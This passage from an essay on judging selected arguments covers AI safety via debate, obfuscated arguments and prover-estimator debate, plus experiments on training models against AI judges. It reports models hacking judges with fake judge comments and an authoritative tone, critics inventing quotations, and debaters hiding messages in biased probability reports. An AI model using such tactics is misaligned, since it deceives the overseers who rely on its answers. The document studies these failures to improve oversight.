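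Grim thinks the parodies show that the innocent-looking possibility premise needs as much support as the claim that God exists, and that the argument doesn't supply it. He doesn't think they prove the argument invalid. Someone can consistently accept that God is possible and deny that the island is. This verdict is weaker than Gaunilo's, and it seems right, because a defender who finds a good reason to treat the cases differently has answered the parody.

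The council member can use old bridges to build a parody of the adviser's argument. She takes several that lost money and asks whether the adviser's method, applied to the forecasts available when they opened, would have produced premises she would have accepted. Then she does the same for bridges that made money. Suppose she would have approved 60% of the arguments for the failures and 70% of those for the successes. Her approval is then only 1.17 times as likely for a bridge that makes money as for one that loses it, even if nobody searched for the argument. This test estimates her error rate for the kind of argument in front of her, unlike a test on unrelated arguments.

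To pass the test, the adviser has to add a premise that is true of the new bridge but not of the failed ones, such as that it will have electronic tolls. The listener should then ask whether electronic tolls would have saved the old bridges. The ferry company could abuse the test by searching through dozens of parodies for one with a false premise that she overlooks, so she should trust a selected parody less, as she would any other selected argument.

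### Limits on the search

Having more arguments to choose from makes the chosen one much less reliable, so the council could try to reduce N, the number available to the adviser. The adviser could agree to settle the premises before anyone knows which conclusion those premises favour, or to hand over the first argument they find.

Banerjee and colleagues analyse a related commitment, in which two firms each select a pass-or-fail test for their own product before learning how good it is. Each firm wants a buyer to choose its product. The buyer sees how hard each test was and whether the product passed. Without tests, she would pick the worse product half the time. With the tests the firms choose, she does so about 23% of the time. The best pair of tests for her, one that a third of products pass and another that two-thirds pass, would cut this to 17%. If both products were given the same test,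 the figure would be at least 25%. So self-interested firms can choose fairly informative tests if they have to choose before they know the results.

For the bridge, the adviser could lodge a plan with the council's auditor before anyone surveys the traffic. The plan would name the forecasting model, set out the ten premises with blanks for the figures, and specify what result would count against the bridge. Banerjee and colleagues assume the buyer can verify that each firm followed its procedure, but the council would have to arrange that check. A dated plan proves only that the adviser wrote it by that date. The adviser could still have run a private survey first, or lodged thirty different plans and later shown her the one that worked. To prevent this, the council could publish every plan, commission the survey itself and choose the survey dates after the deadline for lodging plans.

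It is much harder to check whether an adviser complied with a request for the first argument, because a hundredth draft can look exactly like a first one. Even a small chance of cheating makes a passing argument much weaker evidence. Suppose the council member thinks the adviser probably kept the promise, but sees a 20% chance that the adviser secretly tried a hundred candidates. The ratio for a passing argument is then 1.9, instead of the 10 it would be for a single candidate, so her credence should rise only to 17%. The ratio falls this far because a cheat nearly always finds an argument that passes and an honest adviser seldom does, so about 85% of the passing arguments she could see come from cheats.

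Before reading the adviser's argument about the bridge, the listener can write down her own estimates of traffic growth, construction costs and interest rates, or ask an engineer for estimates without saying what they are for. This precaution doesn't require her to trust anybody. The adviser can then no longer push each figure to the edge of what she would find reasonable, but still decides which quantities the argument uses.

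### Short arguments and separate lines of support

Shorter arguments leave less room for selection. If an adviser can state each premise in three acceptable ways, an argument with ten premises has 59,049 versions and one with three premises has 27. These versions overlap too much to count as independent candidates, but the adviser still has more choice with ten premises. A council member with an hour can also spend twenty minutes checking each of three premises, but only six minutes on each of ten. She should count claims rather than premises, because one premise, such as "this bridge is like the one at the port", can contain several claims.

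Several short arguments can be better than one, provided each supports the conclusion by itself. Suppose a listener hears three arguments, based on a traffic forecast, the record of similar bridges and a bank's willingness to lend against the tolls. Each has a likelihood ratio of 3, and their errors are unrelated. Together they multiply the odds by 27, raising her credence from 10% to 75%. If she later discovers that the traffic forecast is worthless, the other two still leave her at 50%. If all the support had come from one argument with a ratio of 27, finding it worthless would return her to 10%. She can therefore test how much depends on a single mistake by removing the strongest argument and checking how much support remains.

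An adviser with a large pool of arguments can imitate this kind of support. At the original pass rates, three unselected arguments that all passed would have a combined likelihood ratio of 1,000 and raise the listener's credence from 10% to 99%. But if the adviser picked them from a hundred candidates, at least three would pass 32% of the time even if the conclusion were false. The ratio is then about 3, so her credence should rise only to 26%.

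The listener can ask for more arguments than the adviser chose to show. A pool of a hundred arguments contains about twenty that pass if the conclusion is true and about two if it is false, so a false conclusion would supply at least five only 5% of the time. If the adviser can produce five, the likelihood ratio is about 20 and her credence should be 69%. This calculation again assumes that her errors are independent. They would not be if the adviser reworded one argument five times, or built five arguments on the same traffic survey. She should check whether a single false fact would ruin any two of the arguments.

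Agreement among several speakers can also mislead a listener. Sanesi and Vaccari show that with three or more informed speakers, it can be an equilibrium for everyone to tell the truth if the listener believes whatever all but one of them report. No speaker acting alone can change the listener's mind by lying, so lying only makes that speaker worse off. They don't claim that this holds when speakers coordinate, as three consultants hired by the adviser may well do.

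### Critics who stopped reading

The adviser may finally point out that nearly everyone who has read the full report agrees with it. Philip Trammell's essay *But have they engaged with the arguments?* explains how this could happen even if the argument is bad. People who find the first round of arguments unconvincing usually stop there, so mostly convinced people go on to the second, and the same happens in each later round. Trammell supposes that how compelling an argument seems to someone is its true strength plus a random error. After a few rounds, the people who know the case best are mostly those whose errors favoured it.

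The effect is stronger when the case is a long chain of plausible steps. Suppose 1,000 people start reading the adviser's report, and a fifth of the remaining readers disagree and stop at each of its ten premises. About 107 finish, and all of them believe the conclusion. The other 893 stopped at different premises, 200 at the first, 160 at the second and only 27 at the tenth. The believers can truthfully say that everyone who read the whole report agrees with them, and that whichever premise a critic rejects, 80% of the people who considered it accepted it, even though 89% of those who began the report rejected the argument.

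In this example, agreement among those who finish has a likelihood ratio of 1, since anyone who disagreed would have left whether or not the bridge will pay. The number who finish can still be informative. If only a tenth of readers gave up at each premise, 349 would reach the end instead of 107. So the council member should ask how many people started, and count those who left as critics even if no two of them had the same complaint.

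Some critics stop reading because they are lazy or can't follow the reasoning. In a very technical subject, the few people who finish may be the only ones able to judge the argument, and they may be right. A listener can't distinguish this case from Trammell's selection effect by looking at who remains. A fairer test would pick competent readers at random, pay them to read everything, and ask each how confident they are in the conclusion and what objections they have. An adviser could still influence the result by making the report so long that even paid readers skim it, or by opening with a claim that makes the most likely critics refuse the job.

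## Debate between AI systems and flaws nobody can locate

When the council member asks the ferry company to attack the adviser's argument, she is using a rival to find errors she would miss. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems in a similar way. Once a system knows more than its supervisors, they can't tell directly whether its answers are good. If they reward the answers that look best to them, they may train something like a very capable bridge adviser.

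In the debate proposal, two AI systems each answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them said the most useful true things, and that system wins while the other loses. The systems, which can be copies of one model, learn from the results of many such debates. Afterwards, people can ask the trained system a question without holding a debate.

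In the paper's example, two AI systems debate where to go on holiday. One says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Each statement answers the one before, so the debate covers only one of many possible lines of argument. The judge still learns something about the arguments she doesn't hear, because each debater had a reason to pick the strongest reply it could find.

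In a debate about the bridge, the opponent would attack whichever of the ten premises it thought weakest, perhaps the one about traffic growth. The adviser would support that premise with two or three more claims, the opponent would attack one of those, and so on. Eventually they might argue about whether a roadside counter recorded 9,400 vehicles a day last year. The council member can look that up, and if the adviser's figure is wrong, the adviser loses the whole debate.

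Irving and colleagues hope that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", since a liar has to defend every part of an argument and an opponent needs to find only one flaw. They say only experiments can show whether this is true for a particular kind of judge and question.

### What unlimited debaters could prove

A result from complexity theory gives some support to this hope. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If two debaters play perfectly and can exchange a polynomial number of statements, this program can correctly decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

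Counting primes shows how a weak judge can find an error with the debaters' help. Suppose one debater claims that there are 78,499 primes below a million. The true number is 78,498. The judge can't count them, but she can ask how many are below 500,000. The debater gives the correct number, 41,538, which leaves 36,961 for the upper half, one too many. The opponent points to the upper half, and the debater has to split that range the same way. After about twenty rounds, they disagree about a single number, and the judge can test whether it is prime.

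The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. In each round, the opponent has to know which half contains the false count. An opponent who knows only that the total is wrong has to guess, and a single wrong guess loses the debate because the challenged count is correct. The chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is about one in a million. Irving and colleagues call their result an analogy and don't expect real AI systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

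### Repairs after debates between people

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe tests of debate that they ran at OpenAI in late 2019, with people playing the AI systems. The debaters knew more physics than the judges and argued about short, tricky questions, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. One debater defended the right answer and the other a worse one. The goal was for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

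Even motivated judges who spent about an hour on a free-form debate were unreliable. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions or pretended not to understand them. Barnes and colleagues therefore introduced rules under which each debater makes a few short claims, the other raises objections, and the next round is about one disputed objection. The judge decides the whole debate on its last round.

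Dishonest debaters could still escape by changing what their words meant. Cross-examination makes this harder by letting the opponent question a copy of the debater, saved at the moment the debater made a statement. If the bridge adviser has used "traffic" in two senses, the opponent can ask the copy which it meant. Either answer damages one of the premises, and the copy can't tailor its answer to the premise the adviser is now defending, because it has no record of the later debate. Nobody can copy a human debater, so in the tests a teammate who had read only the earlier part of the debate could answer instead.

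Barnes and Christiano describe another repair, for debaters who made only true claims that together suggested something false. The honest debater had to attack one of the claims, even though all of them were true. Under the new rules, the honest debater could also choose, in every round, to argue about which answer the claims supported. In the bridge example, the opponent could then challenge the step from the ten premises to the conclusion, as well as the premises.

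### Arguments with a flaw that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano then found a problem they could not fix. A dishonest debater could often make an argument that both debaters knew was wrong, although neither could find the mistake. In such an obfuscated argument, a few flawed steps are enough to ruin the conclusion, but there are too many steps to find a flaw by searching at random. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. Repeatedly splitting a false claim, as described earlier, produces arguments of this kind in formal logic.

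Barnes and Christiano's simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Nobody had published those primes when they were writing, but a computer can quickly show that the number isn't prime, because some tests detect that a number has factors without finding them. For any odd prime n, dividing 2^(n−1) by n leaves a remainder of 1. For 15 the remainder is 4, so 15 isn't prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal that its factors are 3 and 5.

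Suppose two debaters disagree about whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater says it does, reports the result of a test, and gives a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater says it doesn't, picks a number X, and claims that there is no such factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can only reply that there is a mistake somewhere. If they could always say which claim was false, they could keep narrowing the range until they found a factor.

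The dishonest debater can say the same about the honest proof. Whichever argument they examine, the debaters end up at a small claim that one calls true and the other calls very probably true. Any such claim the judge checks will always be true in the honest argument and almost always true in the dishonest one, so she would have to check an enormous number of claims to tell the arguments apart.

Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat debate. The honest debater could explain that finding a mistake in the proof should be much easier than finding a factor, so failing to find a mistake is stronger evidence than failing to find a factor. They were more worried about the physics questions, because there they could construct obfuscated arguments that looked no different from honest ones.

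For comparison, Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest arguments about physics. Each had around thirty claims with less than half of it written. At the points where a judge would decide, the debaters' largest disagreement was over whether a claim was about 100% or 96% likely to be true. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect. Such small disagreements matter because there are so many claims. If thirty independent claims each have a 96% chance of being true, the chance that they are all true is 29%.

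The judge can't solve this by rejecting long arguments in which every step matters, because honest arguments can have that form too. She also can't insist that debaters explain how they really reached their conclusions, since an expert may know the answer from experience and need a much longer argument to convince a layperson. In a 2021 interview with Filan for the podcast AXRP, Barnes said that debate is very inefficient at drawing out this sort of knowledge. If an AI system trusts a rule of thumb because it worked throughout its training data, the judge might have to go through the data to check it.

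One reader suggested holding a separate debate about whether an argument is obfuscated. Someone replied under the post that this is the obvious next step, but that an expert's suspicions may be hard to justify to a judge. For instance, a physicist may sense that one approach to a problem will get messy but be unable to say why.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust an argument only if it is small enough that a random search would find a single flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws would make it wrong. Suppose an argument has 1,000 claims and the judge checks twenty at random. If a single false claim ruins the argument, she has a 2% chance of finding it. If ruining the argument takes a hundred false claims, she has about an 88% chance of finding at least one.

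This weakens the case for relying on the ferry company as a critic. A critic lowers f, the pass rate for false conclusions, only when it can find errors and expose them.

### Writing out every step

An opponent can find errors more easily if the arguer has to write out every step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains a method called doubly-efficient debate, in which the honest debater and the judge both need to do only limited work. Suppose an AI system reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. It writes down each step, including its judgement of whether each study has clear flaws. The opponent names one step that is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater needs little more computing power than the review itself, even against a much more powerful liar.

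Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how little of a debate the judge has to read. If a computation has a million elementary steps, the opponent can name any one of them in about twenty bits. The judge reads those bits and then three more, which give the result of that step and its two inputs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any problem an efficient debate can decide, the judge needs to read at most a logarithmic number of bits. This proof also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. It leaves open what happens when that power is limited, or when the judge has to answer questions about human values.

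Writing out every step can also take too long. Suppose a system solves a problem in 1,000 steps of its own, and a person would need 1,000 simpler steps to check each of them. The full argument has a million steps. The system could instead write only its own 1,000 steps and expand whichever one the opponent picks, for a total of 2,000. But then the opponent has to identify which of the original steps is wrong, so obfuscated arguments become possible again.

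### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

In prover-estimator debate, the opponent no longer has to find the false claim. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a revision of work they first released in 2025, give the two systems different jobs. The prover defends an answer, and the estimator says how likely each claim is. They proceed as follows:

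1. The prover gives an answer, and the estimator gives a probability that the main claim is true. The prover earns a small bonus if the two agree.
2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims that would settle it.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together.
4. These imply a new probability for the original claim. If it has moved in the direction the prover named, the prover gains points in proportion to the change, and if it has moved the other way, the prover loses points.
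5. The prover picks a subclaim, and they repeat the process with that one. At the end, a human judge decides whether the last claim is true, and they score the estimator's probability against the verdict.

Whatever the prover gains, the estimator loses.

Suppose the prover says the bridge will pay for itself because traffic will be high enough and repairs cheap enough. One of these subclaims is false, and neither system can tell which, but the estimator has other evidence that the bridge will lose money. In an ordinary debate, the opponent would have to attack one subclaim, and half the time it would pick the true one and lose.

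Here the estimator gives the main claim 0%, and the prover says this is too low. The estimator then gives each subclaim 50% and adds that they are never both true. The main claim needs both, so its probability is still 0% and the prover gains nothing. If the prover then says that 50% is too low for the traffic subclaim, it gains half a point when the judge finds that subclaim true and loses half a point otherwise. The prover is only guessing, so it gains nothing on average.

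The estimator has to specify how the subclaims are related. If it had treated them as independent, two probabilities of 50% would have implied 25% for the main claim, and the prover would have gained points for saying that 0% was too low.

Now suppose both subclaims are true and the prover knows it. If the estimator gives the same numbers, the prover picks either subclaim, says that 50% is too low, and gains half a point when the judge agrees. If the estimator instead gives both subclaims 100%, the main claim's probability rises from 0% to 100%, and the prover gains points for having said that 0% was too low.

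Later rounds count for more, so that an estimator can't gain by lying early and telling the truth at the end. In an example of this size, the bonus for agreeing at the start is worth 0.25, and changes in the main claim's probability count for half as much as errors at the end. A truthful prover gets 0.25 from a truthful estimator. An estimator that lies in either of the ways described above gives the prover 0.5. A prover that falsely says the bridge will pay averages zero, but would have earned 0.25 by admitting it won't.

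Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any prover strategy, some estimator can give probabilities that the prover can't, on average, tell from the truth. This estimator needs more computing power than the prover, but not too much more if each claim has only a few subclaims. The formula for the computing power it needs includes the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in a round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the bridge adviser would have to introduce the ten premises in small groups.

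The guarantee also applies only on average over many questions. That is useful for training, which aims to reward honesty more than dishonesty over many debates, but the judge can't tell for certain who is right from the score in one debate.

### Stability

A truthful prover can count on winning only if the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims can't greatly change the probability of the main claim. Suppose each subclaim's probability is wrong by at most ε. The argument has stability ρ if the main claim's probability is then wrong by at most ρ times ε, however the errors combine, so a smaller ρ means a more robust argument.

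For the bridge, ρ is 10, because the conclusion needs all ten premises and, by Adams's theorem, the doubt about the conclusion can equal the sum of the doubts about the premises. Adams and Levine's telephone survey is much more robust for its size. Its conclusion that at least 600 people are Democrats is false only if at least thirty of the 629 reports are false, so ρ is 629 divided by 30, or about 21.

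Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. The claim that most studies support the drug is wrong only if at least a quarter of the favourable studies are wrong, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are.

Without stability, the estimator can do better by lying. Suppose the debaters use scores designed for arguments with ρ up to 4, but the prover has a true claim that depends on twenty subclaims. A truthful estimator would give away a bonus of about 0.06. A dishonest one can consistently give the main claim 0% and each subclaim 95% by saying that exactly one subclaim is false. The prover knows that every subclaim is true but can pick only one, and gains 0.05 for showing that 95% was too low, which is less than the bonus a truthful estimator would give away.

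A truthful estimator would give the same numbers if one of the twenty subclaims were false and nobody knew which. The scoring therefore can't reward the true argument without also rewarding the false one, so it rewards neither.

This is why the method needs stable arguments to be useful but not to be safe. If a prover can find only unstable arguments for a true answer, the people using the method may miss that answer. But an estimator can still win against a false argument, whether or not it is stable. If the prover has both a stable and an unstable argument for the truth, training should teach it to use the stable one.

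Stability is hard to define correctly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that an earlier version of the paper defined it with conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the main theorem. The corrected definition uses the overall probability of each subclaim.

Mathematical proofs are usually unstable, because one false step can invalidate the whole proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future systems could write the mathematical parts of an argument in Lean and use prover-estimator debate for the rest.

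### Rejecting an argument for being fragile

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method in which the opponent can win by showing that an argument is too fragile. The arguer splits a claim into subclaims and says which of them are true. If the opponent shows that the argument's fragility, ρ, is above an agreed limit, the arguer loses. Otherwise, the opponent picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the argument's structure, and the debate continues with that subclaim. The opponent doesn't need to know which subclaim is false.

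Suppose the arguer says that 66 of 99 published papers support a claim, and a majority would be enough. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 papers don't really support it, so checking one of the 66 at random has at least a one in four chance of finding a mistake. If the arguer instead says that 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, one mistake could change the result, and the opponent can object that the argument is too fragile.

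If ρ is 4 in every round and there are three rounds, each debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie, and about 300 debates would catch it with 99% probability. If every claim has 99 subclaims, a full search would have to cover 970,299 final claims. Li and colleagues prove that this works for each question, not only on average. Each debater's best strategy is to be honest, whatever the other does.

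They also prove that no method can do much better if it can learn about human judgements only by asking for them. The number of questions has to grow like ρ to the power of the number of rounds. In the earlier construction, which splits a false claim in two ten times, ρ is 2 in each round, and 2 to the tenth power is 1,024. There are also 1,024 final claims, so debate is no better than checking them at random. This agrees with Barnes and Christiano's conclusion that we can trust only small or robust arguments.

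If the council member set a limit of 4, the adviser's ten-premise argument would fail before anyone had found a false premise. This wouldn't show that the bridge will lose money. The adviser could return with a more robust case, such as evidence that two-thirds of a large group of similar bridges paid for themselves, if that is true and the council accepts a majority as enough.

### A correct answer supported by selected claims

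Even if debate leads to the right answer, the debaters can still choose what the judge hears. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study a debater that wants to win and to communicate something unrelated to the question. Many sets of true claims may be enough to win, so it can choose the set that serves its other aim. The adviser might correctly argue that the bridge will pay for itself but take every example from one contractor's successful projects. The council would make the right decision about the bridge but might form too high an opinion of the contractor.

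Holland and colleagues analyse a version of doubly-efficient debate in which the debater reports probabilities and small errors are not penalised. The debater can bias each report slightly without affecting its chance of winning, and the total information hidden this way can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose that the opponent also look for errors that persist over several rounds. This reduces how much a debater can bias its reports without penalty, but it gives the judge more work and addresses only the kind of hidden message they studied.

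### When people dispute the final verdict

All these guarantees depend on the judge being right about the last, simplest claim. That is a reasonable assumption when the claim is a traffic count, but in a moral debate the last claim may be the one people disagree about.

Irving and colleagues raised this problem in their original proposal. They describe a game in which two debaters can see a photograph of a cat or a dog but the judge can't, and say someone could easily expect debate to work there but doubt it would work for complex moral questions. They ask whether debate could persuade people to give up moral feelings that were wrong to begin with. People tend to judge arguments by whether they already believe the conclusion, so a judge may reject a premise that both debaters accept.

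Suppose the slaveholder from the earlier example judges a debate about whether slavery is wrong. The honest debater argues well, and the dispute narrows to whether an enslaved woman's suffering matters as much as the slaveholder's. The slaveholder says it doesn't, and the honest debater loses. Debate has worked as the theory describes, because the answer to the large question follows from his judgement about the small one, but the theory offers no protection if that judgement is wrong.

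Irving and colleagues suggest using several judges, giving more weight to the better ones, or training people to judge. A majority vote helps when judges make separate mistakes, but not when most of them share a prejudice. If each judge has a 70% chance of giving the wrong answer, a majority of three is wrong 78% of the time and a majority of eleven is wrong 92% of the time. Giving more weight to better judges requires identifying them, and people who disagree about slavery will probably disagree about who judges it well.

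A judge may also hold moral views that contradict each other, such as the four claims in the population paradox. A debater can defend the Repugnant Conclusion, or attack transitivity, using only claims that the judge already accepts, and the judge may reject any attack on those claims. The result depends on which conclusion the debater chose. The opponent could point out the contradiction, but the judge would still have to decide which claim to give up. This problem doesn't arise in the proofs because they rest on the assumption that true answers to the subclaims always lead to the true answer to the main question.

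Moral arguments raise bigger problems for debate than instability. An argument with three necessary premises has a ρ of only 3, so it may be robust enough for debate and still lead to the wrong answer because the judge is wrong about one premise. Moral decisions can also require weighing several considerations, while a debate follows one line of argument. Irving and colleagues say that following one line works perfectly when a simple operation such as addition can combine the considerations, but they aren't sure that it works in general.

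Debate could still help with the factual parts of a moral question. If the adviser wants the council to demolish forty homes without compensation, a debate might establish how many of the owners could afford to move, or whether the bridge could go somewhere else. The council member would still have to judge whether the demolition was fair.

Irving and colleagues propose testing debate on subjects where people who answer alone tend to be biased, to see whether debates of two or three steps reduce the bias. Such a test needs some agreement about which answers are biased. Researchers could use moral errors that nearly everyone now recognises, but today's judges would no longer be tempted by most of them.

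## Experiments in which AI systems compete to convince a judge

Training an AI system to win a judge's approval could make its answers better or only more convincing. To find out which happens, researchers use questions with known answers, usually in mathematics or programming, and hide the answers from the judge. They then compare how often the judge approves with how often the system is right. Researchers call it judge hacking when a system wins approval by exploiting the judge's errors instead of being right.

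The judge in most of these experiments is another AI system, because training needs far more verdicts than people could give. The system being judged can usually choose its own answer, whereas the bridge adviser has to defend the client's answer. Selecting for the judge's approval could therefore improve the answers as well as their appearance.

### Selecting for approval without an opponent

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained small language models on school mathematics problems. A model wrote four answers to each problem and then judged its own answers without seeing the correct one. Training pushed it towards the kind of answer it had accepted and away from the kind it had rejected. After two rounds, the approval rate had risen from 72% to 94%, but only 20% of the answers were correct, about the same as before.

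In the model with pass rates t and f, t stayed at about 96% while f rose from 65% to 91% in one run, so the likelihood ratio of an approval fell from about 1.5 to 1.07. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of approval, accuracy rose by three points and the gap between approval and accuracy barely changed, so rewarding approval caused the damage.

Adding judges did not solve the problem. Zhou showed the answers to a panel of three models from different developers and counted an answer as approved only if all three accepted it. The panel still accepted 55% of the wrong answers. When Zhou trained a model to satisfy the whole panel, the share of its wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The judges tended to miss the same errors, so requiring all three to agree gave much less protection than three independent checks would.

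Selection can do this without any training. In best-of-N selection, a system writes N candidates and submits the one the judge rates highest. Zhou had a small model write 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems and ran hidden tests on them. The judge approved about 47% of programs picked at random and 88% of those it rated highest, but the share that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%. The judge's rate of accepting wrong programs, f, was about 45%, so N times f was around 7. At that value, an approval carries little weight under the earlier formula.

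Selection works better if the judge can compare candidates directly. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had a judge score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. Picking the highest-scoring response gave only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have given over a random choice. In a separate test with two responses per prompt, asking the judge which was better raised the figure from 21% to 61%.

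Zhou's most effective remedy was to make the judge write down its own answer before using the candidate answer. This reduced the share of wrong answers the judge accepted to 1.2%, from 72% when it was only told to recompute the answer. When the judge solved each problem without seeing the candidate answer, it approved 97% of correct answers and about 1% of wrong ones, which gives an approval a likelihood ratio of about 80. Such an approval would raise a 20% credence that an answer is correct to 95%.

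The council member takes a similar precaution when she writes down her own traffic estimates before reading the adviser's. But this precaution works only for a judge who can solve the problem. Zhou's judge solved 93% of the mathematics problems by itself. On the programming problems, the smallest judge's own solutions were mostly wrong, and writing them first slightly widened the gap between its approval and the test results.

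Zhou's main result also comes from a deliberately unfavourable case, in which the models had to answer without reasoning at length. This kept their accuracy low and left many wrong answers to make more convincing. When they could reason, they started at 84% accuracy, and training produced a gap of only about nine points. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts) describes a similarly unfavourable case in its re-examination of a well-known 2024 experiment, which seemed to show that training on human approval teaches models to mislead people. In one of the experiment's settings, the model saw so little of each story that about 87% of the questions were unanswerable. It could not learn to be right, so it could gain approval only by being persuasive. After the reviewers fixed this and other faults, training appeared to make the model much more accurate.

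Stronger models can first improve at the task and later learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems like those in a US mathematics competition. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each solution by voting eight times, and the reward was the share of votes in favour. The trained model's accuracy started slightly below the judge's own accuracy of about 66% and rose to 72.6%, then fell while the reward kept rising.

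By then the model had found easier ways to win. It declared problems flawed, wrote in an authoritative tone and inserted comments that seemed to come from the judge. When training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Kenton and colleagues also let the judge compare two solutions, as in Landesberg's test, but the model learned to hack that judge even faster. Direct comparison seems to help a judge choose among existing answers, but not to protect it from a system that keeps adapting.

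### Training with an opponent

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in experiments from 2023 and 2024, judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy, in which one AI system argues without an opponent. This was true at least when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. But in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found that when judges could read all the text the debaters could, they were not consistently more accurate after debate than when they answered alone. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was the first study to show that training debaters could make a judge more accurate.

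In their 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues added a critic to the training that had gone wrong. The same model wrote a solution and then a critique of it, and the judge read both. The critic's reward was the share of votes that the solution lost.

Accuracy now peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic recovered about 45% of the gap between 72.6% and 77.3%. The gain is only two percentage points, and the calculation overstates its certainty by treating repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The stability matters more than the gain because, without known answers, nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that collapses after its peak is hard to use.

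The critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely conceded anything. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning but also quibbled about matters such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers.

In preliminary runs, the critic's arguments grew longer until it won almost every time. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a post about the study that accuracy then collapsed. The team therefore limited the critic's visible text to between 50 and 150 words, while its hidden reasoning could be any length. The limit prevented the collapse but could also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably produces judge hacking unless the rules restrict the players.

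Brown-Cohen and Kenton are not very worried that the critic may lie, because they keep only the system that writes solutions and discard the rest of the debate after training. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues a case regardless of the truth. This defence is less useful to the council member, who needs a correct verdict in a single debate about one bridge.

When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting it to fewer than fifty words, the critic made more false claims. It invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question, and the judge often accepted this. When the solver could reply to the critique, its accuracy returned almost to its level with the stronger judge. The replies also used capital letters and accusations, so it is not clear why they helped.

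Another test distinguished a model's ability to find errors from its ability to expose them to a judge. Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic for bringing the judge to the right verdict, whether the solution was correct or not. The critic improved only slowly. The same model could learn to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, so the difficulty was in convincing this judge of the truth.

Another group reported a similar experiment in July 2026. Solutions improved during training, but the judge rejected more and more of the correct ones. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, often without identifying a real error. In a version with more turns, it first agreed with the solution and then attacked it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer answer. Kenton and colleagues note that this group's model had nearly mastered the problems before training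 began, which left less room for useful criticism.

Solutions improved while the judge was getting worse because training still favours correct solutions if they earn more reward on average than wrong ones. If the judge accepts 10% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, a correct solution earns twice as much reward on average. But the judge then rejects 90% of correct solutions and 95% of wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of about 0.95, so someone who hears only that it rejected a solution learns almost nothing about whether the solution is correct.

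### Picking the best of many solutions and critiques

*Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), by the research group Arcadia Alignment, is the closest experiment to an arguer with a candidate pool. For each of 28 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, read each exchange and gave a probability that the solution was correct. The group could then calculate how accurate the submitted solution would be if the solver chose the one the judge rated most likely to be correct from any number of solutions up to 20. The questions covered programming, coloured-grid puzzles and proofs in Lean, and the group chose ones that Claude usually got wrong or only sometimes got right.

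Without a critic, going from one candidate to 20 made the submitted programs less accurate but raised accuracy on the grid puzzles by about 20 points. So more candidates can help or harm, depending on whether the judge tends to prefer correct answers to that kind of question.

Adding a critique reduced judge hacking on programs and Lean proofs. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on programs and puzzles but lowered it on Lean proofs. Giving the solver an equal amount of additional thinking helped less than the debate on programs and puzzles, so the extra text does not fully explain the gains there. On Lean proofs, the additional thinking helped more than the debate.

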